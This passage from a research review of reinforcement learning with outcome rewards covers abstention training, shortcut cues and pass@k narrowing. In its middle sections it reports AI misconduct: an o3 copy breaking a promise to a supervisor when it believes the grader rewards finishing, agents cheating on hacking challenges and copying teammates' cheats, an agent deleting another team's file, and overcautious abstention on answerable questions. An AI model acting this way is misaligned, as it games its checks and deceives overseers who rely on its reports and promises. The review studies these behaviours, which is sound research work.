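| Unanswerable training data removed | 4.4% | 3.1% | 67.5% | 0.5% |
| SFT stage only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 55.4% | 17.3% |
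| Full Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |

The starting model abstained twice as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones, so its few abstentions were weak evidence that it had noticed a flaw. When Liang and colleagues trained it without the unanswerable questions, it almost stopped abstaining on either kind. A falling abstention rate can therefore mean that a model has stopped abstaining indiscriminately, not that it has stopped noticing flaws. Adding five examples to the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, enabled the starting model to say what was wrong with 44% of the unanswerable questions without any further training.

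Abstain-R1 answered more questions correctly than the starting model, and Liang and colleagues conclude that it preserved performance on answerable questions. But it got ten percentage points fewer right than the version trained without unanswerable questions, partly because it declined to answer a fifth of the answerable ones. When the researchers removed the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the model declined 36% of them.

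The right penalty depends on how sure a model should be before it answers. If a wrong answer costs 1 and "I don't know" earns r, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Abstaining is better when

$$p<\frac{1+r}{2}$$

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied r while training two models on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know".

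| Reward for "I don't know" | Chance of being right at which the choices tie | Granite 2B abstains | Qwen 4B abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model never gains by abstaining when the reward for it is −0.5, and neither model abstained. When the reward was 0.3, Granite, which originally got about 47% of the questions right, stopped answering altogether. Qwen, which had started at about 67%, still answered most questions. With the option to abstain but no training, Qwen had answered 27% of the questions wrong and 65% right. After training with the 0.3 reward, it answered 10% wrong and 48% right. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

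A reward for abstaining has no effect if the model never abstains during training. On maths problems without answer options, Granite wrote "I don't know" three times in 10,000 answers. With eight answers per problem, about one group in 400 would have contained such an answer for RL to reinforce, and after training the model never abstained. The same difficulty may explain why the smallest model in Shi's experiment learned so little when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable. Jha and colleagues got Granite to abstain on 39% of the maths problems by using SFT before RL, but the share it answered correctly fell from 46% to 35%.

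*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a more generous reward, which gives full marks both for answering correctly and for openly expressing uncertainty. A model could therefore maximize its expected score by abstaining every time, but Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55% of a set of factual questions. Its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22% to 40%. Out of 100 questions, it would now get about 18 right and 27 wrong, whereas before it got about 22 right and most of the others wrong.

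### How often current models guess

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with a test of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The firm reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high reasoning effort and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026). It later reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026).

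These figures do not isolate the effect of the training method, because the models differ in pretraining, later training and how much they reasoned during the test. The questions also concern facts a model may not know, which is different from noticing that a question is flawed. But rewards alone can produce differences this large. By the same measure, Jha's Qwen model guessed 79% of the time before training and 20% after RL with a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know". Developers would have to test copies of their current models saved before and after RL to find out how much it contributed to those models' rates.

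## Does outcome reward make models rely on shortcut cues?

A model can also overlook evidence because something easier already predicts the right answer. Researchers have planted such shortcut cues in training, and RL taught models to follow them. But RL can also make a model stop following a cue it relied on before training. Which of these happens depends on whether the cue predicts the reward.

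### Why the easier cue tends to win

If the longest option is correct in every multiple-choice question in a training set, a model gets the same reward for picking it as for working out the answer. As in the earlier example with three cues, the reward then strengthens reliance on the shortcut just as it strengthens reliance on the real evidence.

The contest is rarely equal, though, because a network represents some features more strongly than others. Take a similar toy model with two cues, the real evidence E and a shortcut S, which both always agree with the right answer in training. Suppose the network represents S twice as strongly, so S enters the sum as +2 or −2 and E as +1 or −1. Both weights start at zero. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the strength of its cue, so the weight on S grows twice as fast. Since S is also twice as strong, it contributes four times as much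 to the total. When the model is right 95% of the time, the total is

$$\underbrace{2.355}_{\text{from S}}+\underbrace{0.589}_{\text{from E}}=2.944$$

If we remove S, the model is right only 64% of the time. If we reverse S to point to the wrong answer, it is right 15% of the time. Further training increases the weights on both cues in the same proportion, which makes the model even less accurate when they disagree. Training the model to imitate right answers, without a reward, would have the same effect because it would change the two weights in the same proportion.

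Shortcuts were a familiar problem long before RLVR. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) reviews them and describes a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In a typical case that Zech and colleagues reported in 2018, a network was trained to detect pneumonia using labelled examples rather than rewards, and it learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

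### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example from RL uses CoinRun, a simple video game. An agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its reward by reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used training levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going to the end earned the same reward as going for the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

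The trained agent didn't ignore the coin completely. It missed the visible coin somewhat less often than expected from chance contact, which the researchers estimated by working out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, so the coin itself seems to have had only a weak effect on the agent's behavior.

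A little variety in training solved the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level, and the resulting agent collected coins wherever they were. The reward was unchanged, but the end of the level now predicted it slightly less reliably.

### Measuring how easy a cue is

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether language models trained with RL rely more on cues that are easier to detect. They trained GPT-2, a small early model, to continue film reviews, rewarding positive text if the prompt contained a certain signal and negative text otherwise. A second model scored how positive the text was. Each prompt could also contain a cue that tended to appear with the signal but did not affect the reward.

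To measure how easy a feature is to detect, they trained a classifier on it and calculated how many bits were needed to transmit the correct labels along with the classifier. An easy feature needs few bits because the classifier quickly becomes accurate. They then varied the share of training prompts that contained the cue without the signal, which are the only prompts from which the model can learn that the cue is irrelevant. The last column of the table gives the share the model needed to earn a high reward on new prompts of this kind.

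| Signal that determined the reward | Misleading cue | Bits for signal | Bits for cue | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 159 | 897 | None |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 174 | 113 | 1% |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" | 207 | 117 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 907 | 171 | 50% |

The harder the signal was to detect relative to the cue, the more counterexamples the model needed. The last row probably overstates what the model learned, because with many counterexamples its reward fell sharply on prompts that contained both the signal and the cue. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had started to write negative text every time, which is right for every counterexample and doesn't require counting spaces.

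### Planting cues in RLVR

Cruz's experiment used small models and a reward for tone. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted cues in the RLVR training of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepts images. The model predicted the average quality rating people had given a picture and earned a reward if its prediction was close enough.

Li and colleagues added a line of text to each prompt, using four kinds of line with two versions each. One kind described the picture's source as good or bad, and another gave an unverified preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50. The other two contained no information about quality. One was an arbitrary letter, A or B, and the other was a neutral sentence that appeared either eight times or once.

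For each kind of line, the researchers trained one model with the line as a predictive cue. About 90% of the time, the better pictures came with one version of the line and the worse pictures with the other. They trained a control model on the same pictures with the lines shuffled. They then tested the models with the cue matching the picture's quality, with the cue reversed, and with the cue removed.

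The table gives the correlation between the model's ranking of the pictures and people's ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column shows the average rise in the same picture's rating when the researchers swapped the version that went with bad pictures for the one that went with good pictures.

| Cue | Model | Cue matches | Cue reversed | Cue removed | Rise in rating |
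|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A or B | Before RL | 0.611 | 0.618 | 0.613 | −0.01 |
| | After RL with predictive cue | 0.843 | 0.799 | 0.821 | 0.11 |
| Repeated sentence | Before RL | 0.591 | 0.637 | 0.613 | −0.03 |
| | After RL with predictive cue | 0.891 | 0.594 | 0.827 | 0.59 |
| Good or bad source | Before RL | 0.727 | 0.407 | 0.613 | 0.24 |
| | After RL with predictive cue | 0.881 | −0.027 | 0.781 | 1.36 |
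| Preliminary rating | Before RL | 0.823 | −0.315 | 0.613 | 0.82 |
| | After RL with predictive cue | 0.878 | −0.011 | 0.760 | 1.37 |

The control models scored between 0.81 and 0.83 in every condition. All four models trained with a predictive cue did better than their controls when the cue matched, and worse when it was reversed. A developer who tested them only on data like the training data would have thought they judged pictures better than the controls.

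The column for removed cues shows whether models learned to use the cue instead of learning about the pictures. The models given the letters or the repeated sentence did as well as their controls once the cue was gone, so the cue had not replaced that learning. The models given a description of the source or a preliminary rating scored only 0.781 and 0.760, against about 0.82 for their controls. They had learned less about judging pictures, but they were still much better at it than before RL. The researchers trained only one model per condition, so small differences, such as those for the letters, could be chance.

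The model already relied on some of these cues before RL. When the preliminary ratings were reversed, the untrained model did worse than any of the trained models, ranking the pictures partly backwards. Changing the preliminary rating moved the untrained model's score for the same picture by 0.82 points, but moved the score of the control model, which was trained with shuffled ratings, by less than 0.01. RL with shuffled ratings therefore taught the model to ignore a cue it had relied on, much as training weakened the interfering cue in the earlier toy model.

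### Needless searches

A model can rely on a shortcut and still answer correctly. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 mathematics problems. The researchers attached a cue to all the factual questions, then put the same cue on new mathematics problems and counted how often the model searched.

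| Cue during training | Searches on advanced problems, with and without cue | Searches on grade-school problems, with and without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Request to put the answer in tags | 23.4% and 1.7% | 9.5% and 0.0% |
| Label like a web index entry | 22.6% and 2.7% | 40.1% and 0.9% |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5% and 1.8% | 21.3% and 1.2% |

With the web index label, the model searched on 40% of the grade-school problems instead of 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed (83.0% with the label and 84.4% without). The reward depended only on the final answer, so a useless search did not lower it as long as the answer was right. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed these searches either.

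Not every predictive cue had this effect. Labels that look like Python code predicted the need for a search just as well when attached to the factual questions, but they raised searches on mathematics problems by no more than 3.5 percentage points. The model seems to have learned the connection more easily when pretraining had already linked the label with looking things up.

Labels attached to the mathematics problems also had little effect on which tool the model used for factual questions. During training, the model got much better at factual questions but made almost no progress in mathematics, and Yang and colleagues conclude that a shortcut forms only once the model uses a tool competently. A simpler reading is that the model associates a cue with whatever behaviour RL is strengthening at the time. On this reading, the mathematics labels had little effect because the model was learning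 almost nothing new on those problems.

Weaker cues had less effect. When 80% or more of the training questions with the answer-tag cue were factual, the cue raised searches on the advanced problems by 12 to 22 points. At 70% or below, it changed them by at most about two points. The researchers ran each condition only once, for 30 steps, so the threshold could well differ for another cue or a longer run.

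### What does RL add?

Neither Li's experiment nor Yang's included a model trained by SFT with the same cues, so they can't show that RL makes models more prone to shortcuts than imitation does. The nearest comparison is with a supervised experiment by Lovering and colleagues (2021), whose design Cruz and colleagues adapted for RL. In both experiments, models relied more on features that were easier to detect, and counterexamples reduced their reliance on the misleading cue. The models trained by RL struggled more when the signal was hard to detect, but Cruz and colleagues suggest that this is because RL is less likely to find the best solution at all.

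There is still reason to expect a difference, because SFT also teaches the model to mention whatever evidence the worked answers mention, including evidence that an outcome reward would leave out. But worked answers may contain their writers' shortcuts, which SFT would also teach. An experiment could settle this by planting the same cue in both kinds of training and reversing it after training.

RL can also make a model use more of the primary evidence. In a test without planted cues, Li and colleagues replaced the model's written reasoning with reasoning it had written about a different picture. Before RL, this swap reduced the correlation between the seven-billion-parameter model's ratings and people's ratings from 0.601 to 0.053. After RL, the correlation fell only from 0.893 to 0.809, because the trained model was judging the picture more directly and depending less on its own text. A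 32-billion-parameter model still depended more on its reasoning after RL, and its correlation fell from 0.819 to 0.393.

### When the cue is what the grader wants

A tag or a label predicts the reward only in some tasks, but the grader's preferences predict it in all of them. A model could therefore earn high rewards by working out what the grader will accept and doing that. As long as the grader accepts only what users want, this model would behave just like one that tries to do what users want.

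*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates the two by changing what a model believes. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. To change those beliefs, the researchers train the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but the model might disbelieve it or recognise that it is being tested.

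One copy of the model learns from documents describing a grader that prefers one way of writing a list in Python and users who prefer another. A second copy learns from documents with the preferences swapped. If 70% of the first copy's programs use the style its grader prefers, and only 30% of the second copy's programs use that same style, the model favors the grader's preference over the users' by 40 percentage points. Changing only the grader's preference wouldn't be enough, because the model might infer that users share it.

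The researchers applied this to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at several stages of an RL run that had no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership grew during the run. Preferences changed comparatively little when the documents left out the grader and set users, the leadership and an invented European law against one another. That makes it less likely that the later copies had just become more responsive to documents in general.

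Another experiment tested whether the model would break a promise. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and was then unable to finish the task without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that values honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leadership that values finishing the task.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
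|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late copy was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. RL had made its honesty depend more on its beliefs about the grader, rather than simply making it dishonest. The 87% figure was also close to the late copy's rate before it read any of the documents, so even then it behaved much as if finishing the task was what counted.

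This is one run of one model, and the researchers saw the upward trend in only some of their tests. They checked the method on models they had trained by SFT to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. Those models also show that SFT can produce a preference for the grader. An accompanying article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), covers two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. In one, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the preference for the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, the preference changed much less.

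To seek reward, a model has to take into account not only the task but also who will judge the result and how. This doesn't fit the idea that reward narrows attention, although the set of reasons the model acts on does become narrower.

### Mistaking a shortcut for the task, or taking it knowingly

The CoinRun agent had no way to learn from its training that the coin mattered and the end of the level didn't. The late copy of o3, however, sometimes acknowledged in its reasoning that its developers wanted honesty before it broke the promise. Only the CoinRun agent had failed to learn what the task was. This resembles the difference between missing a flaw in a question and noticing it but answering anyway.

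Telling a model not to take a shortcut can help show whether it has mistaken the shortcut for the task, because only a model that recognises the shortcut will know what to change. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted hacking challenges, and many cheated by looking up published solutions or reading the answers from the testing system. The strictest instructions against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. The models could evidently recognise most of these shortcuts once they were told explicitly what was forbidden, though some cheated anyway.

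Seeing another agent cheat can make a model more likely to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with over 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, which is hard to explain if they were only trying to get their work accepted. Some of this behaviour may be imitation, a habit models acquire in pretraining.

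Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios with ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Among the 20 models, the average cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so the rate can differ greatly even between models from one developer.

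The individual figures are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The figures also don't isolate the effect of RL, because the models differ in every stage of their training. But leading developers all use RL heavily, so a rate as low as 0.8% suggests that RL doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. A low rate is weaker evidence about shortcuts that a model has mistaken for the task, because these can look like honest work until someone tests the model on cases where the cue no longer predicts the right answer.

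## Does outcome reward reduce the range of solutions a model can find?

A model trained on outcome reward can learn to rely on a cue that predicts the reward and neglect other evidence. It can also learn to rely on a method that earns the reward and neglect other methods. The model might then be right more often on its first try but solve fewer problems when given a hundred tries at each. Researchers have found this pattern in several small open models, though the losses are smaller and less consistent than early reports suggested.

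### Counting solutions over many tries

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. The table shows the average over the two problems.

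| Tries (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

On the first try, the trained model does about three times as well as the base model. By the seventh try, the base model has overtaken it, and with 256 tries the base model almost always solves both problems.

Nobody knows a real model's exact success rates, so researchers sample n answers to a problem and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate the chance that k answers picked at random from the n would include a correct one:

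$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@k measures whether a model can solve a problem, not how many methods it can use. A model that drops two of its three methods for a problem keeps the same pass@k if the third method is reliable. Pass@k also can't distinguish a lost solution from a very rare one. If RL had cut the success rate on the second problem to 0.01% instead of zero, the trained model would still have only a 2.5% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries.

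### The crossing in real models

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found such a crossing in many models when it compared RL models with their starting models on three kinds of task.

| Task | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Six sets, from grade-school problems to competition exams |
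| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Three sets checked by running the code |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Two sets, without the multiple-choice questions |

The RL models solved more problems on the first try, but the base models caught up and passed them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of tries. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 128 tries per problem on some tests and 1,024 on others. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the largest Qwen base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 tries.

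They also trained their own models. In one run, first-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. Six RL algorithms, including GRPO, gave similar results. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but making the trained model's sampling more random did not close the gap.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL makes a model better at finding solutions it already had, without giving it fundamentally new ones. The crossing alone doesn't show that the model gains no new solutions, because it could gain some while losing more. They also report that on one competition exam, the RL model solved almost no problem that the base model couldn't, and that the base model gave high probabilities to the tokens in the RL model's answers. But the probability check covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each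 model. A model can also give every token in an answer a high probability and still almost never write that answer. If each of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about one in 10⁴⁶.

Imitation, by contrast, widened the range of problems a model could solve. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with SFT on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored above its base model at every k, although SFT caused more forgetting than RL in the experiments on general abilities. However, the SFT model learned from a much stronger model's solutions and the RL models did not, so the difference may not be due to the training method alone.

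### Why likely answers pull ahead

On-policy training can reward a model only for answers it writes. As we saw earlier, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time learns nothing from about 85% of its groups of eight answers. At a 30% success rate, that share falls to 6%. A solution that the model writes once in 10,000 tries would appear in fewer than one group in a thousand.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit as a leash that ties a model to its starting point. The limit isn't absolute, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, and training could in principle raise that probability. But a solution so rare that it is never sampled can't earn a reward directly.

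Sampling explains why rare solutions fail to gain, but not why they would become rarer. For that, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, look at how training on one problem affects another. For a small update, the change in the log-probability of answer y′ to problem x′ is approximately

$$\eta \times K \times A$$

Here η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of the answer being trained on, and K measures how similarly the two answers depend on the model's weights. Suppose algebra works on most training problems, but one geometry problem needs a diagram. Each time algebra succeeds, training makes it slightly more likely on the geometry problem too, which leaves less probability for the diagram. The 2% solution can disappear this way even if the model never trains on that problem.

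Nguyen and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Average pass@256 over four tests fell below the base model's level after about 300 steps and kept falling. The trained models also gave lower and lower probabilities to correct answers that the base model had written, and larger drops in probability accompanied larger falls in pass@128. However, a drop in probability may only mean that a model has started to word its correct answers differently.

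The remedy they tried is better evidence for their explanation. They trained only on problems that the base model rarely solved, with a penalty for abandoning its earlier behaviour, and pass@k rose during training instead of falling. The penalty may have contributed, so the rise can't be attributed entirely to the choice of problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise locates the risk of losing solutions in problems that the base model rarely solves. The base model has no solutions to lose on problems it never solves, and it has enough solutions to easy problems that it can lose some and still solve them.

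### One format takes over

Most studies of RL start from models whose pretraining data is secret, which makes it hard to know what RL amplified. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models on a mix of general mathematical text and three sets of worked problems. Two sets had solutions written as code, and one had solutions in ordinary language. Each set had recognisable features, so the researchers could tell which one an answer resembled.

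They then used RL on grade-school problems, rewarding only the final answer. Before a model with 150 million parameters had gone through the problems once, almost all its answers were short Python programs, the format of one dataset. First-try accuracy rose most during the same period. Pass@64 fell slightly towards the end.

A less common answer format can come to dominate if it is accurate enough, because training reinforces each format according to how often it produces a right answer. In one model, 62% of answers initially followed one code format and 28% another, but the second became dominant. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, that format dominated instead, even though its answers had been less accurate at the start, and the model ended up worse than the one in which the second format had prevailed. Among models with a billion parameters, solutions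 in ordinary language usually prevailed.

Schwartz's students also settled into particular key sequences, but they had nothing to gain by switching, whereas the models usually settled on their most accurate format. Dropping a format need not reduce understanding, since models trained on the grade-school problems also improved on harder competition problems. The narrowing was partly avoidable. With a stronger KL term, one model kept some solutions in ordinary language, matched the original run's first-try accuracy and held its pass@64 steady. But in Yue and colleagues' tests, a weak KL term left first-try accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much lower, so the term isn't a dependable remedy.

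### Better scores from random rewards

If RL often amplifies habits a model already has, a reward might raise the model's scores without being correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct.

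The random rewards were unrelated to whether an answer was right. But Qwen already had a habit of reasoning by writing Python-like code, without running it, and its answers were more often right when it did so. Under random and other uninformative rewards, the share of answers that used such code rose from 65% to more than 90%. These rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2, which lacked an equally useful habit.

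Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, GRPO's safeguard against large updates. Clipping typically stops reinforcing a token once its probability has grown by about 20%. A token at 50% can therefore rise to 60%, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, which favours whatever the model already tends to write. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that this bias is too weak to teach a model anything useful. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it gives few wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

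Qwen's training data may also have included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, describes an experiment that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem 54.6% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B only 3.8%. On a new test that could not have been in Qwen's training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

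Memory of the test can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. The study used two copies of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after its developers had switched to a more selective mix of data. Both copies trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, but how much each gained depended on what pretraining had already enabled it to do. When the later copy had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier copy gained 2.9. When the earlier copy had written them, the later copy gained 4.5 points and the earlier copy 0.6.

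Mao and colleagues also report that the later copy went from 13.5% to as high as 80%, but that was the best of 16 runs in a group that gained only 4.5 points on average. Results from random rewards can vary widely between runs, so a researcher who publishes only the best run can make random rewards look reliably effective.

A higher score after RL is therefore weak evidence that a model understands something new, since some of the gain may come from using an old habit more often. *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a run with uninformative rewards as a control. The control shows how large a gain is possible without any information about the right answers. It doesn't fully separate old habits from new learning, because correct rewards might strengthen the same habit and also teach something else.

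### Lucky answers, cut-off answers and chance

One of several objections to Yue's result is that a model can get answers right by luck. Answers on the AIME, an American competition exam, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. According to Wu and colleagues, Wen and colleagues therefore proposed counting a problem as solved only if the reasoning is also correct, and RL looks better by that measure.

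The base model probably gets more problems right by accident, because its answers vary more and so give it more chances to include the correct one. In an experiment in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026), a small Qwen model gave an average of 18.2 different answers to each problem before RL and about four afterwards.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the rarest successes were lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind them. Among grade-school problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25, and the RL model for 23 out of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for five out of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the RL model for four out of six. Luck can't explain the programming results either, since guessed code rarely passes a whole set of tests. But the hand checks cover few problems, especially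 on the hard exams, where a lucky answer would matter most.

Yang's own objections are statistical. Points along a pass@k curve reuse the same sampled answers, so they tend to rise and fall together, and a visible crossing can be due to chance. Yang tested nine public RL models for both a statistically significant lead at small k and a significant loss at large k. Only one narrowly met this standard, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of models tested. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models, and the curves for all four visibly crossed, but three of those crossings were not statistically significant. Some of these tests were too small to detect a modest loss, so they don't rule one out.

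The limit on answer length also matters. Base models tend to give long-winded answers, and an answer cut off by the limit counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, 31% of one starting model's answers were cut off, compared with 12% for its RL version, DeepScaleR, and the curves did not cross. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the curves crossed, with enough evidence to rule out chance, so the tighter limit had hidden the RL model's loss.

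Yang then used the longer limit for 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training set. The table shows each RL model's lead over its starting model, in percentage points.

| RL model | Parameters | Lead with one try | Lead with 128 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | 7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | 11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 5.3 | 0.8 |
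| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 3.7 | −0.1 |

Yang found that the two smaller models lost a little of their range of solutions, but found no reliable loss in the two larger ones. The loss in the smaller models was much less than their gain in first-try success.

The effects of RL also varied widely between problems, which the averages don't show. The smaller starting model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 tries each. After RL, ProRL solved one of them in 105 tries and the other in none. On the problems that ProRL and DeepScaleR had stopped solving, more than half of their answers repeated a single wrong result. For nine such problems, Yang gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution, up to 4,096 tokens long, and it finished correctly only 17% of the time. These failures are hard to attribute to unlucky sampling, and they resemble Qin and colleagues' finding that models stopped solving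 some individual problems during training.

### Does longer training find new solutions?

Most of the RL runs that Yue and colleagues examined were short. Researchers at Nvidia trained ProRL, the small model in Yang's table, for much longer and on more varied tasks, including logic puzzles. They also periodically reset the reference model in the KL term, so that the term didn't hold the model near its starting point. They reported that the model learned to solve some tasks that the starting model had failed however many times it tried. *ProRL is a pretty hard counter*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, concludes more broadly that few training runs apply enough RL to create new behaviour.

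Wu and colleagues tested this by giving ProRL and several other RL models between 1,024 and 16,384 tries at problems in mathematics, science, logic, programming and factual recall. The table shows how many problems each model and its starting model could solve.

| RL model | Solved by both | Only by the starting model | Only by the RL model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B (second version) | 2,388 | 175 | 48 |
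| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 23 | 16 |

ProRL found more new solutions than any other model in the table, but it lost more than three times as many as it gained. Sampling noise alone should produce about equal gains and losses, so the loss is probably real, though extra lucky guesses by the starting models may account for part of it. The models with 14 billion parameters kept 99% of what their starting models could solve.

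Of ProRL's 48 gains, 39 came outside mathematics, including on puzzles such as colouring a network so that no two connected points share a colour. This fits the earlier finding by Zhang, Neubig and Yue that RL raised pass@128 only on tasks that pretraining had covered thinly. Qwen models were pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, so RL has less to add there.

Longer training on the same problems seems to narrow the range of solutions further. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on one set of problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average first-try score on two hard tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times,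 but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. A fall in pass@k can therefore hide real gains, and the variety of the training tasks may matter more than how long training lasts.

### Rewarding success within k tries

Ordinary RL optimizes pass@1, so a drop in pass@k at high k may just reflect that objective. Developers can instead reward a model for solving a problem at least once in k tries. In the simplest version, every answer in a group of k gets a reward if any one of them is right. A right answer then matters most when the others are wrong.

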